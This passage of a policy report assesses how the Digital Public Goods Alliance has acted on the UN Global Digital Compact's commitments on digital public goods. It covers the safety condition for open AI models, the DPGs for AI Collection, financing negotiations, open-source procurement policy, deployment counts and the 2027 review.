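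The safety condition could mean that the developer must take sensible precautions for the model's intended uses. It could also mean that the model must stay safe even after a hostile user has modified it, which is much harder to satisfy because users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed 20 people, five of whom raised dangers of this sort, including cyberattacks, help with weapons and misinformation. These were expert opinions, not test results, but the point about modification is sound.

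The DPG Standard follows the weaker reading. Reviewers check that the developer has described risks, possible misuse, guardrails and the results of its own tests. The published rules neither require an independent attempt to break the safeguards nor limit a model's capabilities. Stinckwich and colleagues criticize the expert group's proposals for also providing no route to independent verification.

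Some developers try to control misuse with "responsible AI" licences, which allow general use but forbid purposes such as surveillance or disinformation. The expert group rejected these licences. Gimpel reports that members thought they were unenforceable, conflicted with the freedom to use open products, and were likely to give developers a false sense of security. Stinckwich and colleagues think the licences are useful for stating what a developer expects, as long as nobody relies on them alone. Such licences offer little protection against someone who already intends to break the law.

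The best argument for open release is that it gives people outside a few large companies some control. A government can inspect the model, adapt it to local languages and keep running it if the supplier raises prices or withdraws. Independent researchers can find faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. One interviewee also feared that, as research moves into private laboratories, knowledge will become private property.

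The best argument against it is that developers cannot undo a release and do not fully know what a model can do. A model that looked harmless in testing may become dangerous when somebody combines it with new tools or trains it further, and the developer may never find out. One interviewee proposed releasing a system in stages, starting with papers and supervised access, and publishing the weights only once its risks were better understood. A developer could do this before applying to the Alliance, but the Standard does not require it or recognise the earlier stages.

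The weight each argument deserves depends on the model. The Khmer farming assistant would be of very little use to an attacker, but a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software could do serious damage. For this reason, some of the research reviewed by Stinckwich and colleagues recommends basing a model's openness on its risk and capability, which seems better than a single answer for all models.

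The Alliance's data rule probably excludes a larger number of dangerous models than its risk questions do. Developers of the most capable models rarely publish all their training data, so few of those models could qualify. But this is a side effect of a rule about openness, and the rule would not exclude a powerful model whose developer published everything. The Compact has no such filter, so governments that promote open models under it have to judge the danger themselves.

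### The DPGs for AI Collection

On 29 October 2026 the Alliance launched the DPGs for AI Collection, a selection of digital public goods for people who build or use AI. The Secretariat runs it with the UN's International Computing Centre, the Open Data Institute and Digital Futures Lab. They present it as a way to put the Compact's commitments into practice (Digital Public Goods Alliance, *DPGs for AI Collection*).

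The selection criteria build on the DPG Standard. They give priority to products that suit places with few resources or fields that AI developers have neglected, are useful in at least one stage of developing or running AI, and have documented impact and safety practices. The criteria cover software, datasets and content as well as models, so a tool for cleaning data could enter the Collection without containing any AI.

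The launch announcement from the Digital Public Goods Alliance mentions trusted data infrastructure, semantic parsers (programs that turn ordinary language into a form computers can process), language datasets, safety tools and a platform for comparing models. It doesn't describe any of these as a model. The list may be incomplete, but an open model would have been an obvious thing to announce. Any model in the Collection must be a digital public good with open training data, and in July there were only three AI systems in the Registry to choose from.

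## What the Alliance has done since adoption

The DPGs for AI Collection is one of the few recent projects that the Alliance presents as carrying out the Compact. Otherwise, the Alliance has cited the Compact mostly at UN meetings, to persuade governments to repeat or strengthen the Compact's language on digital public goods. The Alliance's announcements about open-source policy, climate tools and deployment do not mention the Compact, and that work would probably have gone ahead without it.

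In November 2026, the Digital Public Goods Alliance added ClimWeb to its climate collection. ClimWeb is an open platform that the World Meteorological Organization's African office provides to national weather services. It does much of what states call for in paragraph 45(c) of the Compact, on data for disaster early warning. According to the Alliance, 34 national platforms now run in 31 countries and have issued more than 3,600 alerts. The alerts began in 2022, two years before the Compact, so the project did not result from it.

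### Other UN negotiations

#### Financing for development

In October 2024, a few weeks after the Compact's adoption, the Alliance's Secretariat sent a submission to the UN's negotiations on financing for development, which cover aid, tax, debt and private investment. It quoted paragraph 14 of the Compact and said it was "imperative" for the new agreement to reflect the Compact's emphasis on digital public goods.

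In the submission, the Secretariat also made requests that went beyond the Compact. It wanted donors to move existing aid away from proprietary technology and adopt open-source policies like Norad's. It also asked for more money from foundations, and for incentives for developing countries to release their own systems as digital public goods. It argued that donors often pay for similar software several times over, which leads to small pilots that never grow and systems that cannot exchange data. If donors backed shared open products instead, one could pay for the core software, another for technical help and a third for national roll-outs.

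The negotiations produced the Sevilla Commitment, which the UN General Assembly adopted in August 2025. In it, states support "financing plans" and coordinated investment for digital infrastructure and digital public goods, and promise technical support. They also invite countries to bring digital public goods projects to a UN investment fair, and mention digital public goods in clauses on scientific cooperation and financial inclusion. In these clauses, states do not tell donors to stop buying proprietary systems or to adopt open-source policies. Supporting financing plans is also a weaker promise than the increase in funding states had already accepted in the Compact.

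#### The Internet Governance Forum

On 24 June 2025 the Alliance co-organised a high-level session with ministers and officials from several countries at the Internet Governance Forum in Norway. The Forum is an annual UN meeting for discussion and does not negotiate texts. According to Digital Watch's *High Level Session 2* (2025), the moderator, Thomas Davin of UNICEF, reminded the audience that the Compact included a commitment to increase funding for digital public goods.

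The speakers mainly offered software rather than money. Brazil's deputy secretary for digital government said her country would release its rural environmental registry, which covers 8 million properties, as a digital public good. The Alliance recognised one module of it that November. Nigeria's digital minister, Bosun Tijani, suggested that his country should open-source its interbank settlement system. He also complained that people focus too much on the "open source element" of digital public goods and forget interoperability and trust.

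#### The twenty-year review of the World Summit

The UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, set goals for internet access and digital development. UN members reviewed progress towards those goals in December 2025.

The Alliance set out its views for the review in *Twenty years in the implementation of outcomes of the World Summit* (2024), a form dated 8 November. It wanted more attention to digital public infrastructure, greater use of digital public goods to address climate change, and a less frightening account of AI that included open systems. It also worried about "open-washing", in which suppliers present partly open products as fully open, and wanted to protect the term "digital public good" as a "de facto trust mark".

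The form gives the Alliance's full definition of digital public goods, but just after mentioning the Compact it loosely describes them as things that people can use and adapt freely, which is close to the draft wording that negotiators had dropped. The Secretariat has since taken a more practical step against open-washing. In 2025 it began listing on the Registry exactly which code repositories it had reviewed, to make it harder for a supplier to use the recognition of one component to promote its other products.

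In the form, the Alliance also claimed credit for the Compact's language on digital public goods. It wrote that paragraphs 14 to 17 mention them heavily "as a result of this advocacy", meaning its own submissions and those it had encouraged its members to make. A month earlier, in the financing submission, it had credited the "consistent advocacy" of countries. Both accounts could be true, since some of those countries were members. The form is useful evidence that the Secretariat worked through its members, but its purpose was for organisations to list their main contributions, so the Alliance had reason to emphasise its own role.

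On 17 December, states adopted the result of the review, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). In paragraph 17 they call digital public goods and digital public infrastructure "critical drivers" of inclusive digital transformation and recognise that both need more investment. Their definition of digital public goods nearly matches the Compact's but leaves out the words "do no harm".

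There seems to be no public explanation for this omission. The Compact's definition still stands, but a government that dislikes the condition can now cite a newer UN definition that omits it.

Some of the Alliance's supporters had hoped for much more. In its *Consultation World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS)+20 Zero Draft* (2025), Open Knowledge Foundation Germany asked for specific commitments to support initiatives like the Alliance, and for targets for adopting open technology. It also wanted states to present digital public goods as a remedy for the market power of a few large companies. Paragraph 17 contains none of this. States mention concentrated market power in paragraph 31 but don't connect it to digital public goods.

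The Compact's language on digital public goods largely survived another negotiation in the review, although the South Centre had reported reluctance to reuse it. In the December text, states repeat most of the Compact's definition of digital public goods but only "note" its approaches to data governance and AI governance. Digital public goods were probably one of the less contentious parts of the Compact.

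### Government policy

The Alliance has also been trying to use national policy to change what software governments buy. It says that at its 2024 annual meeting in Singapore, it launched a call for members to work together on open-source policies. The Alliance's *2025 State of the DPG Ecosystem* (2026) dates the launch to 2025, perhaps because the Secretariat published the call then. Twenty-four member organisations took part.

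Countries had told the Alliance that the lack of a clear policy made digital public goods harder to adopt. A health ministry that wants to use DHIS2, for example, may have no rules about who approves an open licence, who pays for maintenance, or whether staff may publish their improvements.

The Alliance and its partners launched a global survey of open-source policies in June 2025. Melissa Muñoz, a policy researcher for the Alliance, turned the research into recommendations. She then interviewed people involved in government open-source work, some at the annual meeting in Brasília that November. On 6 November 2026 the Alliance released the Open Source Policy Builder, a tool based on this research. It helps governments write an "open-source first" policy, under which officials consider open products before proprietary ones.

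The launch announcement does not name any government that has used the tool to adopt a policy, and it is too early to expect many. A policy also needs people to carry it out. Kenya set up its national open-source office in 2025 with help from a programme led by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNDP and funded by the European Commission. The office coordinates adoption and advises on policy across the public service. Many governments would need similar outside help before a written policy made much difference.

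In an account of its sessions at the Internet Governance Forum, the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2025) said that the 50-in-5 campaign was helping turn the Compact's principles into action. But the campaign began in November 2023, ten months before the Compact. It had 32 participating countries at the end of 2025 and 43 by November 2026. Its goal is digital public infrastructure, so the number of participating countries does not show how many use digital public goods.

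### Money

There is little sign that funding for digital public goods rose as states promised in paragraph 17(e). There seems to be no public total for spending before or after adoption, so nobody can check the promise directly. The indirect evidence is discouraging, since the Digital Public Goods Alliance describes 2025 as a year of "sharp cuts in development assistance" that left countries with less money to sustain their digital systems. Donors may have protected digital public goods while cutting other aid, but there is no clear evidence that they did.

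The Alliance's own grants from the Gates Foundation and Norad began too early to be good evidence of a response to the Compact.

The Alliance has tried to attract money in other ways. In 2025 it called for better financing of the digital public goods that countries use in their infrastructure, and held an online donor roundtable with the OECD, the economic organisation of mostly rich countries. At its meeting in Paris in November 2026, participants said most consistently that digital public goods needed better ways to sustain themselves. The Alliance reported that much of this was about "shifting how existing funds flow", which is close to the commitment to reallocate funding that the co-facilitators removed from the Compact in Rev.1.

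Public procurement is one of the Alliance's priorities. When a ministry hires a company to adapt an open product, the contract could also pay the company to contribute its improvements to the shared version. Other countries would then benefit from money the ministry was going to spend anyway. This seems more realistic than waiting for new aid, although it works only where governments already have software budgets.

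#### Who should pay

Some civil society groups object to the UN's reliance on private investment. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum calls for structural reforms* reports that the Forum, in its submission to the World Summit review, criticised the failures of market-led connectivity and called for public financing, community-driven digital commons and international tax justice.

The same objection applies to the Compact. Paragraph 17(e) does not specify who provides the extra funding, so a government could leave it to companies or to blended finance, which uses public money to attract private investors. This concern remains after the UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025, in which states recognise the "critical importance" of private investment and list blended finance among the ways to make broadband affordable.

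The objection is stronger for digital public goods than for cables or phone masts, because an investor can charge people for using a network but not for using openly licensed code. Companies can still earn money by installing and supporting open software, and the Alliance hopes local firms will do so. But companies have less reason to pay for routine maintenance that also benefits their competitors, so maintenance probably needs public or charitable money.

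*Financing Digital Innovation Ecosystems in the Majority World* (2026), from the Indian digital justice organisation IT for Change, records a partial reply from UNDP. At an event linked to the World Summit review, UNDP's Yu Ping Chan said that some international financing mechanisms had succeeded and others had not. Chan cited the Digital Solidarity Fund, which dates from the original summit, apparently as a failure. Chan argued that countries could build transformative innovation ecosystems only by investing in digital public infrastructure. Another speaker supported a financing task force that would work with governments, development banks and companies.

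UNDP sits on the Alliance's board, but the Alliance itself does not seem to have answered the critics. It agrees with them at least in part, since it asked for more aid and philanthropic money for digital public goods in its October 2024 submission. But there it mainly criticized what donors buy, and it welcomed private companies building services on open products.

In the December resolution, states invited the ITU to set up a task force inside the UN, without new resources, to recommend stronger financing for digital development and to monitor financial commitments. The task force is due to report in 2027. Its work could produce the first official figures relevant to paragraph 17(e), but only if it counts digital public goods separately from networks and data centres.

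### Membership, products and deployments

The Alliance grew from just over 40 members in November 2024 to 60 in November 2026. Brazil, France, Nigeria and South Africa joined in 2025, and Canada, Kazakhstan and Kenya in 2026. The Alliance's home page showed 259 digital public goods on 19 November 2026, up from 243 in July.

These figures do not measure how many new products people have created. In 2025 the Alliance recognised Wikipedia, Mastodon and the Tor Browser, which had all existed for years. It is also unclear whether the Compact brought in the new members. Countries repeatedly told the Alliance that they used digital public goods in their infrastructure for control over their own systems, lower costs, security and inclusion. These reasons would exist without the Compact, though it may have made membership easier to justify at home.

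The number of products in use is more informative than the number on a list, but it is hard to establish because governments can install an open product without telling its owner. The Secretariat therefore ran a research pilot on 18 software products, combining desk research, consultation with the products' owners and independent verification. In November 2026 the Alliance reported 244 active deployments in 103 countries, about three-quarters of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

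"Active" overstates the progress of many deployments, since nearly 40% were still in the pilot or implementation phase, including 16 of the 22 for MOSIP, an open-source platform for national identity systems. The deployments also differ in scale. India accounts for 32, mostly by individual states, while a single deployment elsewhere may serve a whole country.

Five live national identity systems that run on MOSIP hold about 168 million registrations, and Cambodia's data-exchange system has handled more than 117 million transactions. Ten countries use more than one of the infrastructure products in the study, not counting DHIS2, but the researchers could verify working links between them only in Ethiopia, Tonga and the Philippines. In Tonga, the civil registration system automatically updates the national identity register when it records an event such as a birth or death.

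The Secretariat acknowledges that deployment counts are "insufficient for measuring impact alone". They are even less suited to measuring the effect of the Compact, because there is no matching count from before September 2024 and it is impossible to tell from the pilot whether deployment sped up. The 18 products may also not be typical, since they make up only about 7% of the Registry and the Secretariat had planned the research around infrastructure and climate.

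Even if the count rose, researchers could not tell from it why governments had chosen the products. A national identity system can take years to plan and build, so work on some of the systems now going live must have begun well before the Compact. To detect the Compact's influence, researchers would need to know when each government made its decision and, ideally, what it would have bought otherwise. Interviews with a few of the officials responsible might be more useful than a larger census.

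### The 2027 review

The General Assembly will review the Compact at a high-level meeting during the session that opens in September 2027, on the basis of a progress report by the Secretary-General. Co-facilitators appointed by the Assembly's president will run the preparations, and their decisions about the review's scope will affect how much attention digital public goods receive.

Emrys Schoemaker, who leads work on digital technology at UN University's Centre for Policy Research, argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (2026) that the review of the Compact should have a wide scope. Schoemaker fears that a narrow review would assess only the Compact's own paragraphs, making it accurate but irrelevant to the many other bodies that now shape digital technology, such as the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization and the US-led Pax Silica, which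 coordinates the AI supply chain. Each of these bodies chooses its own members, but a wide review would let every country help assess them all.

This argument is convincing for AI governance but less so for digital public goods. Nobody has yet established what governments have done about paragraph 17, and a review of the Compact's own paragraphs is the obvious way to find out. In a wide review, disputes over AI and computing power could easily draw attention away from a modest promise about open software.

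Schoemaker also recommends peer review, which would help under either scope. Governments would examine one another's records, as they already do on human rights at the UN. For paragraph 17, they could ask each government which open products it had funded, maintained or released since 2024. The answers would not be binding, but they would provide some of the missing evidence.

The Alliance does not appear to have taken a public position on the scope of the review. Its blog posts from late June to late November 2026 do not mention the review. The Secretariat has said it intends in 2027 to survey members about its future work, launch collections on crisis response and on technology for public debate, and bring 50-in-5 to its target of 50 countries. Reaching that target would give the Alliance a clear achievement to present at the review, although the campaign began before the Compact.
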